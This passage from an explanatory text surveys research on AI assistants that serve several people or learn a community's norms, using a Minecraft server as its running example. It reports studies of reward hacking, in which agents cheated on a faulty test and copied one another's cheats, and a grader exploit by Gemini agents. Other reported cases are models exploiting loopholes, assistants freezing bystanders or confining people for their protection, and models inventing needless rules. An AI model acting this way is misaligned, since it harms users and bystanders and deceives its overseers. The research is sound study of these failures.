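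For example, suppose the network estimates a 70% chance that an empty space should hold oak planks. Placing them earns $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$ points on average. At 40%, the average is −0.2, and the assistant should wait until the user's next few blocks make the design clearer. With the same simulated user as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the user's block actions from 200 to 158.

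The simulated user has to resemble a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight ways of simulating them. A simulated user trained purely to score points finished 96% of a house in five minutes, when real people had finished 42%. One that only imitated the recordings was too slow, with 41% finished after ten minutes compared with 80% for people. The version they chose combined imitation with search and reached 75%. They then tested several assistants with it:

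| Assistant | House completed | User's block actions | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what builders do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Trained further to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out a full RLHF assistant, partly because a judge can't easily say whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The results therefore favour assistance games over imitation but don't show whether assistance games beat RLHF.

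Sixteen people then did a practice round and built a house alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had made the walls too tall and the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

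The experiment had one user, one assistant and no bystanders. The reward measures how far the whole grid is from the user's design, so if a neighbour's shed stood on the plot and the design didn't include it, the assistant would earn a point for every block of the shed it removed.

### Giving the user more options

*Empowerment* avoids guessing what the user wants. It measures how much a player's actions influence what happens next. For player $i$ in state $s$, looking $H$ steps ahead, it is

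$$E_i(s) = I(A_i;\, S_H \mid S_0 = s),$$

where $A_i$ is the player's sequence of actions, $S_H$ is the state after $H$ steps, and $I$ is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. The original definition uses whichever way of choosing actions gives the highest value. Work on assistants usually uses the way the player actually chooses, or a simulation of it.

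Suppose a player stands in a hut with four doors and walks towards one at random. A step later they are in one of four equally likely places, and their empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a bot blocks two of the doors, half of the player's attempts leave them where they were. The three possible results then have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. With all four doors blocked, it is zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly blocked repligate in this way when it built a barrier as protection. A bot that maximised the player's empowerment would have kept the doors clear without knowing which one the player would choose.

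*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learned to fill in text that was easy to predict and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use it than a standard assistant that made longer suggestions. It offered fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the standard assistant's. This study, too, had one user at a time and nobody else whose work could suffer.

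### A bystander in the same grid

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested how an assistant that learns to help one person affects another. Its environment, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal square and then get a new goal. The assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes.

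The experiment estimates the bystander's empowerment throughout each game and compares it with what the bystander would have had if the assistant had moved at random. If $J_B$ is the bystander's total empowerment, with later steps counting slightly less, the loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}).$$

A positive value means the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each level of ability. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other helped the user reach their current goal.

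| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates count any loss, however small. In the first two rows, the differences between the two objectives could easily be chance. The objective mattered much more once the assistant could move any box, which made the assistant that pursued the user's goal much worse for bystanders and the empowerment assistant somewhat better. The goal-pursuing assistant often froze the bystander when they came near the user, probably because it had learned to treat the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, since its estimates assumed that the bystander would move at random.

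None of the assistants had the goal of harming the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal square and then stayed on that square. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing them wouldn't have helped the user.

Whether the assistant harms the trapped bystander also depends on the baseline. The baseline here is an assistant that moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander by accident, so leaving them trapped counts as a loss. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the trained assistant would do no harm by staying away.

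The experiment also included an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Suppose a closed gate gives the user 2 bits of empowerment and the bystander none, and an open gate gives each of them 1.5 bits. A bot that maximises only the user's empowerment closes the gate, while a bot that maximises the sum opens it. If the bystander's empowerment has weight $\lambda$, the bot opens the gate when $1.5 + 1.5\lambda > 2$, or $\lambda > 1/3$.

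This second test used 110 layouts in which players had to collect a key before they could enter their goals. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Switching to the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystanders also reached their goals more often, but the users' rewards fell significantly. The test used equal weights, and there is no agreed way to choose better ones. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

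Even with good weights, counting options misses many harms people care about. The experiment estimated empowerment from where players could go, so a bot could empty a neighbour's chest without lowering the neighbour's score. A measure that included belongings would detect the theft, but it would also count a griefer's freedom to burn down houses as something to protect.

### Treating everyone as a user

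A designer might try to avoid harming bystanders by making the agent serve all ten players. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to this case. The agent infers what each of $N$ people wants and combines their rewards, for example by adding them up or by looking only at the worst-off person. Considerate reinforcement learning also weighs several people's prospects, but here the agent has to learn those prospects from the people themselves, who may want incompatible things.

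Suppose one player wants a road straight across a meadow. It is worth 10 points to her and −6 to a neighbour who loves the flowers. A detour is worth 3 to her and 0 to the neighbour. The straight road has the higher total, 4 compared with 3, but the detour is better for the worst-off player. Neither choice is obviously right, and the bot would still have to choose even if it learned more about what the two players want.

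The players also have a reason to mislead the bot, just as judges can gain by exaggerating their scores. If the neighbour knows that the bot adds up rewards, he can act as though the road would reduce his reward by 8. The road's total then falls to 2, and the bot chooses the detour. The first player can then exaggerate too. This problem doesn't arise with a single user, because misleading an agent that shares your goal only makes it less useful to you.

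Fickinger and colleagues used a theorem about voting, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, to show that no way of combining rewards removes the problem completely. If people care mainly about what the agent does later and the method doesn't use chance, the method can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it limits the choice to two outcomes or lets one person decide.

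They also found a partial remedy, which is to make players lose more points by lying than they could gain. Suppose each player directs the bot for several turns, and it carries out every request. It then treats each player's most frequent request as their vote and carries out the winning request once more. A player could gain at most 10 points by changing the winner, and loses at least 2 points each time they request something other than their favourite. To mislead the bot, they have to make false requests in at least half of their turns. With eleven turns, that means six false requests and a loss of at least 12 points, so they do better by being honest. If the bot will act on the result for months, the possible gain is larger, so the players need more turns.

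Even honest requests aren't enough for the bot to find the outcome with the highest total benefit to players, because it learns only each player's favourite and not how strongly they prefer it. Pooled comparisons can lose the same information. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a player. The owner of the tree house may be offline for a week and be left out, while a visitor with two accounts could be counted twice.

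### One agent each, or one for everybody

Players could instead each bring their own agent and let the agents work things out among themselves. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. In each setting, people competed for something limited. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the patient they displaced unbooked.

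| What people share | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software fixes before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar, with patients' details arriving in pieces | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

The agents in the table could message one another, but many made little use of this. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't send messages and had only shared patient notes and the calendar. The notes may have given them enough information.

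A fourth setting is closer to a game server, because one person's agent could directly undo what another person wanted. Groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the item the person had asked for.

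In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had it in view in only 47–67%. Messages often arrived too late for it to read them before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a simple check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5's teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% when they tried again without it. Written rules against overriding other people helped less, and some agents still broke them.

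These results favour a single coordinator when people want shares of the same thing and are willing to tell it what they need. They don't show how to choose whose needs matter, because the designers had already given each computing job a value and each patient a deadline. A single coordinator also isn't always necessary. In the computing setting, teams of four or eight agents did better than the coordinator after Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable work first.

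On a Minecraft server, a coordinator makes sense for a shared farm or another project that everyone is building. For an errand such as fetching logs, it is probably better for the bot to serve the player who asked, within limits that protect the others. It then only has to know what the other nine players would object to, rather than what all ten want. Reading its messages before it starts chopping, as the ordering agents learned to do only when the software forced them, may not be enough to protect a tree house. The owner probably hasn't sent a message about it, because players don't normally have to ask one another to leave their houses alone.

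## Learning a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions

A bot can watch how people on the server behave, since it can't count on the owner of a tree house to send it a message. On its first day, near the neighbour's unlocked chest, it may see one player take five logs and another who badly needs wood walk past without opening it. If someone empties the chest, the bot may read the owner's complaint in the chat. It could also take some logs itself and see whether anybody objects. Researchers call the ability to work out a community's norms from such behaviour and sanctions, and to act on them, *normative competence*.

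The rebukes the bot receives are the most direct evidence of a community's norms, but other players lose logs while it learns this way. Watching other players does them no harm, but it is difficult to learn from because much of what people do has nothing to do with norms.

### Common behaviour and approved behaviour

A behaviour that every player shares may not be a norm. If every player crosses a river by the same bridge, there may be no other bridge, and nobody would mind if the bot swam. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, make the same point about animals that all drink at one water source in a dry landscape. To test whether a pattern is a norm, they would remove the group members' means of rewarding and punishing one another. A pattern that the group was actively maintaining should then disappear, unless its members have internalised it. They would also restart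 the group several times under similar conditions, because a norm should sometimes turn out differently. They cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which nearly everyone in a village shared harvests between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms varied even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

A bot can't restart a server or silence its players, so it has to look for their reactions. Theft can be common on a server even if players shout at every thief, and giving diamonds to strangers can be rare but very welcome. An agent that only imitated these players would learn to steal.

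### Learning from who gets punished

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from how agents react to one another. Agents can punish one another with a beam that temporarily freezes the target. Whenever one agent has another in range, the game records disapproval if it fires and approval if it doesn't. Every agent receives all of these records, including what the agent deciding whether to fire could see at the time.

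Each agent trains a classifier $\Psi$ on the records to estimate the probability that an agent with view $c$ would punish. The loss works as it does for a reward model, but the label is whether the agent punished, instead of which clip a person chose.

The classifier then changes the agent's own reward. On top of what it earns in the game, the agent receives

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi(c) < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish.}\end{cases}$$

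Suppose players who catch someone emptying a chest hit the thief 80% of the time, but hit someone who takes five logs only 10% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, an agent gains one point for hitting the thief and loses two for hitting the player who took the logs. This extra reward teaches the agent whom to punish, but doesn't directly reward it for leaving chests alone. The agent learns to leave them alone because the other agents are also learning whom to punish, and being hit lowers its reward.

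Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in a game about growing berries. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of the field they cover, so the group does best by agreeing on a colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none favour blue. Planting also takes time away from eating, so every agent would rather leave it to the others. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to agreeing on a colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. Classifier groups also did better in 10 runs of a game in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishment.

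Some groups settled on planting blue berries. If agents happened to plant them early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned that pattern and the group enforced it from then on. A newcomer who learned such a group's norm perfectly could help preserve a norm that no member would have chosen.

The results also depended on conditions that a Minecraft server may not provide. When agents learned only from the punishments they saw themselves, they did better than ordinary learners but worse than with the public record. The agents also changed colour to show what work they had just done, whereas a player who has robbed a chest looks like anyone else. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier partway through because otherwise the group's reward rose early and then fell, possibly because once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples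 of it and stops classifying it as wrong. But a classifier that is no longer being trained can't adapt to later changes in a server's customs.

Designers of a helpful bot probably wouldn't want it to punish people. They could instead subtract the predicted disapproval from the reward for the bot's own actions. The records would still cover only occasions when somebody was in range to react, so this penalty might not discourage the bot from stealing from owners who are offline.

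### Inferring a rule from what players leave alone

An agent can also learn norms without seeing any punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) give an agent a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. The agent assumes that everybody follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. If players keep passing up something they would otherwise want, the agent raises the probability of a rule against taking it.

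After seeing other players' actions, the agent updates its belief in each candidate rule $\nu$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \nu)\, P_{\text{old}}(\nu).$$

The agent estimates how likely an action $a$ is under a rule $\nu$ by planning as if it were the other player. It calculates $Q^\nu(s,a)$, the long-run value of the action to a player who obeys $\nu$, including a penalty for breaking it. The probability of choosing $a$ is proportional to $e^{Q^\nu(s,a)}$.

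Take the rule "do not empty a neighbour's chest", and suppose the bot starts with a 10% belief in it. For a player who is short of wood, emptying the chest is worth 2 and walking past is worth 1. Breaking the rule costs 4, so if the rule exists, emptying the chest is worth only −2. The probability that the player walks past is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2} \approx 0.27 \;\text{ without the rule, and }\; \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.95 \;\text{ with it.}$$

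The player walks past, and the bot's belief rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.27} \approx 0.28.$$

The table continues the example. For its last row, suppose the owner complains about 60% of thefts if the rule exists and 10% if it doesn't.

| What the bot has seen so far | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One player who needs wood walks past | 28% |
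| Three such players walk past | 83% |
| Five such players walk past | 98% |
| A sixth player empties the chest | 80% |
| The owner complains about it | 96% |

The theft is evidence against the rule, but the complaint cancels most of that evidence. How much the bot learns from a player walking past the chest also depends on what that player would gain by emptying it. If the first player already had plenty of wood, so that emptying the chest was worth 0 to them, the bot's belief in the rule would rise only to 13%.

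Oldenburg and Tan placed a learner among three experienced agents who gathered apples near a river. The experienced agents followed five rules, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The learner considered 68 candidate rules and learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps. The experiments did not include sanctions, though Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction can be both evidence of a rule and a reason to obey it.

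The learner also accepted many rules that didn't exist. By the end, it had on average found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. No agent ever did, but only because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also accepted several versions of the same rule with different thresholds. On a server, a bot that learned this way would rob few chests but might refuse to do many harmless things.

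Duties were harder to learn than prohibitions. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase them to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner had only 40% confidence in that rule. In another experiment, older agents died and were replaced by newcomers who knew none of the rules. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for just 50 steps, but the group could forget its duties even when they lived for 600 steps.

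The method also requires a list of candidate rules that includes the right one. A bot that considers only "never open a neighbour's chest" and "take whatever you like" can't learn that taking five logs is fine but taking 128 is not. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply likely rules, which would make the approach much more practical for a game like Minecraft.

### Why pointless rules can be useful

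Some of the rules a bot finds will seem pointless. A server might expect everyone to take off their helmet in the town hall, for example. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use the term *silly rules* for rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, as opposed to important rules, such as those that prevent harm.

Silly rules can make it easier to see whether a group still enforces its rules. Suppose someone burns down a house about once a month, and someone forgets to take off their helmet, as a silly rule requires, ten times a day. A newcomer who watches only for arson may need months to find out whether offenders are punished, but seeing how the group responds to the helmets provides evidence within hours. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, silly rules made groups more robust when something shook their members'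 confidence in enforcement, provided that the rules placed little burden on members.

Rules against harmless acts can also give agents practice at enforcing and following norms. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes simulated foragers who could punish one another for eating forbidden berries. Also forbidding a harmless berry helped them learn to punish offenders and to comply. Spotting and punishing an offender takes the same skills whether or not the berry is dangerous, so the extra taboo gave the foragers more chances to learn.

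A bot therefore shouldn't ignore a custom just because it can't see whom the custom protects. Wearing a helmet in the town hall damages nothing, but players who see the bot break the rule against it may reasonably wonder whether it will respect their chests. Not every odd custom is useful, though. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no initial rules, the group converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose.

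### NormGym

Arbitrary rules are also useful for testing, because a language model can't have learned them in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 such rules to test whether current models can learn a norm from the people around them.

The newcomer enters a room, such as a café, with five to nine other characters. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Each game has one hidden norm. Some norms restrict where characters may go, for example by banning use of the left-hand door. Others set a procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns, or require a queue of a certain shape. The rest divide a limited resource, for example by giving each of three social groups its own seats. Characters can always break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then appears on them for one step.

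The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then uses its final belief to play new games, three in the same room and three in a different one. In each game, taking the shortest route would break the norm. Li and colleagues count a game as a *joint success* only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same room | Joint success, new room | Goals reached, same room |
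|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human run for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm. It could usually obey a norm it knew, so its main difficulty was finding the norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each norm, and the table uses only the best result for each. The human result therefore shows that people can solve the games, but an average person might do no better than Claude Opus 5.

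The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against moving within six squares of a character from another group. The game marks every violation with a red X, so one unmarked move was enough to disprove the rule. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves and none received a red X, but the model dropped the rule only after receiving one itself. Most of the people in the study reported relying mainly on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

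The stronger models also invented rules, as Oldenburg and Tan's learner did. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43% of them as having no basis in the norm and another 29% as just restating the instructions. In one case Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out the shape of a queue, then added an exit route and several no-go areas that didn't exist.

Li and colleagues tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms, and tested it on the other 17. The most successful training combined practice in choosing a permitted move and in judging whether somebody else's move broke the norm. On norms it hadn't seen, the model's accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%. But its joint success in full games rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 games), and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. The model improved much more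 at the two exercises than at investigating a new norm. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

Simply punishing violations worked even less well. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of ordinary reinforcement learner from scratch, with a million steps of practice for each norm. Without penalties, the learners reached 98–100% of their goals in the familiar room. When they lost 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, they reached only 11–16%, while joint success rose by only a few points, to 8.0% for one kind and 12.7% for the other. The penalised learners spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the games they did nothing else. A permitted route to the goals always earned more than standing still, but the learners didn't find it reliably. A bot that received a large penalty for every complaint might similarly learn to stand still.

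NormGym is easier than a real server in several ways. The norm never changes, every violation gets an immediate public mark, and the other characters follow scripts. On a server, a neighbour may discover a theft a day later and blame the wrong player, and some complaints may be malicious. NormGym is also harder in one way, because its norms are arbitrary, whereas a language model has already learned from its training that people dislike having their houses chopped up. The results are most relevant to local customs that can't be predicted from that training, such as how many logs a neighbour may borrow.

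### Copying the wrong thing

A newcomer that pays attention to others may copy too much. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer answer difficult exam questions alongside two other agents. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response" without explanation. A newcomer with only a memory of earlier exchanges largely failed to learn the rules, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. It did much better with an extra component that rewrote its messages to match the community's.

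But the rewritten messages also included habits that nobody enforced. In one test, the other agents had to use one symbol and also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer concluded that all four were compulsory. The better a system followed the real rule, the more of these habits it tended to copy, and the copying continued even when the researchers penalised it. Children copy unnecessary actions too, but Wynn and colleagues note that children do so less when an action has a drawback or another explanation.

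Li and colleagues found less of this. They chose eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight. The difference may be partly because a red X shows which move was wrong, while a refusal to answer doesn't show which part of a message was at fault.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents copied cheating that their instructions explicitly forbade. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An agent could submit honest work anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected wrong answer. Agents in a team could see one another's earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if they passed the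 visible tests.

In teams running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat can act as both permission and instruction. Rejecting it removes the permission, but the next agent can still see how it works, just as banning a player who slipped through a wall into a locked vault doesn't hide the gap from other players.

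In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem where no cheats were visible. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate fell to 39%. A bot that stays on a server and remembers everything is more like the agents that continued in the same conversation.

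Cheating also spread when nothing was labelled "accepted". Vaid planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Over three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents issued warnings, it stayed at 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better if it came before the group had accepted the cheat. When it came after, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no "accepted" label.

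Similar cheating has appeared without anyone planting it. Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical problems, and they solved 37 before one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved (Import AI, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

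Learning from a group doesn't have to end this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 of Vaid's trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid's evidence also comes entirely from programming problems that honest work couldn't pass, which makes cheating unusually tempting. Still, a bot that joins a server during a wave of unpunished thefts could conclude that stealing from chests is acceptable. One safeguard is to let the bot infer new restrictions from what it sees, but never that a written rule no longer applies. The bot would then be stricter than the players on any server where people have stopped taking a rule literally.

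### Norms taken from human play

Designers can also work out the norms themselves and give them to the agent. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 96 people playing 3,456 rounds of a road-crossing game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Each starts with 50 points, loses some for every change of speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the driver ends with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

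Yang and colleagues compared the rounds with high combined scores to the rest and found three differences. In good rounds, it became clear early who would go first. The players also wanted compatible things, with one pressing ahead and the other giving way. The researchers measured this by giving each player an angle from 0° (pure self-interest) to 90° (pure altruism), and in the best rounds the two angles quickly added up to about 90°. Finally, the player who gave way was usually the one with the worse starting position or speed.

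The researchers turned these observations into instructions for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had the networks play with people. An agent with the instructions and its human partner together scored 43% more than two people playing together, and nearly four times as much as a person paired with an agent given only a description of the game. The human partners' own results were also best with the instructed agent. When an agent was told to put avoiding collisions first, the combined score was only about 11% lower than with the instructed agent.

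Networks that imitated the human players didn't perform as well as the instructed agent when the agents played one another. The network trained only on the best human rounds did worse than those also trained on poor ones, probably because it never learned to recover from a bad start. Similarly, in Overcooked, agents trained only on recordings of expert pairs played poorly.

A road crossing is much simpler than a server. It has two players who can both see what is happening, and the researchers had a score that showed which rounds had gone well. Nobody outside the game could lose anything. The agent also didn't discover the norms itself, since people had analysed thousands of rounds and written the instructions. But NormGym gives another reason to think that having people write the norms could work for a bot, because GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at following a norm than at finding one. If ten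 players spent five minutes listing what they minded, the bot might need to watch them much less, and they might lose fewer logs.

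## Ambiguous rules and unstated exceptions

Some communities already write down what their players object to. Astral Camp, a community with its own Minecraft survival server, has nine short rules. Its ban on griefing covers destroying parts of other players' bases, "moving or stealing their supplies", killing their livestock and leaving "so-and-so was here" signs, and the list is explicitly incomplete. A bot with access to this list would have enough information to leave the tree house alone.

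The rule is harder to apply to the neighbour's chest. Taking all 128 logs is stealing. A strict reader would also call it griefing to take five and return them the next day, because that is at least moving supplies. The same reader would have to object to a friend who tidies the chest at the owner's request, because the rule has no exception for permission. The rules protect other players' bases but don't cover abandoned houses, so somebody has to decide whether a player who last logged in a year ago still has a base.

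Players may fight wars if everyone involved agrees on the terms and a moderator approves beforehand. This rule covers planned battles, but it is unclear whether two friends who start hitting each other in a field are fighting a war. It is also unclear whether the bot itself is allowed. The server bans add-ons that fully automate tasks such as mining, and players can't have a bot play the game for them. Someone could argue that a bot that has its own account and fetches wood for a friend isn't playing for anybody. The moderators might well disagree, so the bot's owner should ask them before bringing it onto the server.

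### Kinds of ambiguity

Some of these problems come from vague words. "Supplies" surely includes diamonds, but perhaps not a pile of dirt outside somebody's door. Other problems, like the abandoned house, are cases that nobody thought of. Rules can also conflict. Astral Camp asks players to help newcomers get up to speed, and a bot could do this fastest by giving them a neighbour's spare tools.

Players may also ignore a clear rule. If everybody borrows a few logs and nobody complains, the ban on moving supplies no longer matches the server's norm, though the owner of a chest can still invoke it. A bot shouldn't decide by itself that a rule has lapsed, so somebody needs to tell it. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes agents that start from a written policy and refine their interpretation of it using feedback from developers. On a server, the moderators could give that feedback.

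Clear rules can become ambiguous when combined. Suppose a server lets anyone open a neighbour's gate to get through, and lets anyone keep a sheep they find wandering. A bot could open the gate, wait for a sheep to come out and keep it. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found the same problem in a test of airline customer-service agents. The airline's policy barred customers with the cheapest tickets from changing their flights, but it let them upgrade their cabin, and customers in better cabins could change their flights. The policy did not specify whether a customer could upgrade first and then change the flight.

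Cao identified 15 gaps in the airline's policy, which affected seven of the 50 test tasks. Three models succeeded in 37% of their attempts at these seven tasks and 51% of their attempts at the other 43. GPT-5, the best of the three on the other tasks, had the largest drop, from 64.5% to 32.1%. Only one reading of each rule counted as correct, and GPT-5 often chose another that was just as defensible. When the test's maintainers later revised the tasks, they allowed the upgrade trick in one and refused it in another under the same clause, though one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both.

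A set of retail tasks also had gaps in its policy, but the gaps did no harm because the software blocked the disputed actions. A game server can similarly let owners lock their chests, but the lock would also stop a visitor from borrowing five logs that the owner would gladly have lent.

### The letter and the purpose

A literal reading at least makes the bot predictable. On Astral Camp's server, it would keep the bot out of the chest. On a server whose only rule is "don't steal", a bot that reads rules literally could empty the chest and claim to be borrowing the contents. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. The stronger models identified the ambiguity and used it to pursue their own goal. A bot that earns points for logs is in much the same position, and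 getting better at interpreting rules won't necessarily make it more considerate.

The bot could instead consider what the rule is for. A ban on moving supplies presumably exists so that players find their things where they left them. On that reading, taking five logs and leaving a note is probably fine, while taking 64 could spoil the owner's plans. The bot could also move the whole chest away from a spreading fire, which a literal reading would forbid.

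However, a purpose can justify too much. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. Earlier passengers had told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, it locked them in to keep them safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much the same to repligate when it took "protect" as a reason to build a barrier.

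He and colleagues also had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules, adapted from principles that Anthropic had written for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. The team measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p(y)$ of reasonable readers reaches verdict $y$, then

$$D = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

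Suppose nine of twelve readers think that taking five logs from the chest breaks the rule. The disagreement is 0.81 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split. If all twelve agree that taking 128 logs breaks it, the disagreement is zero.

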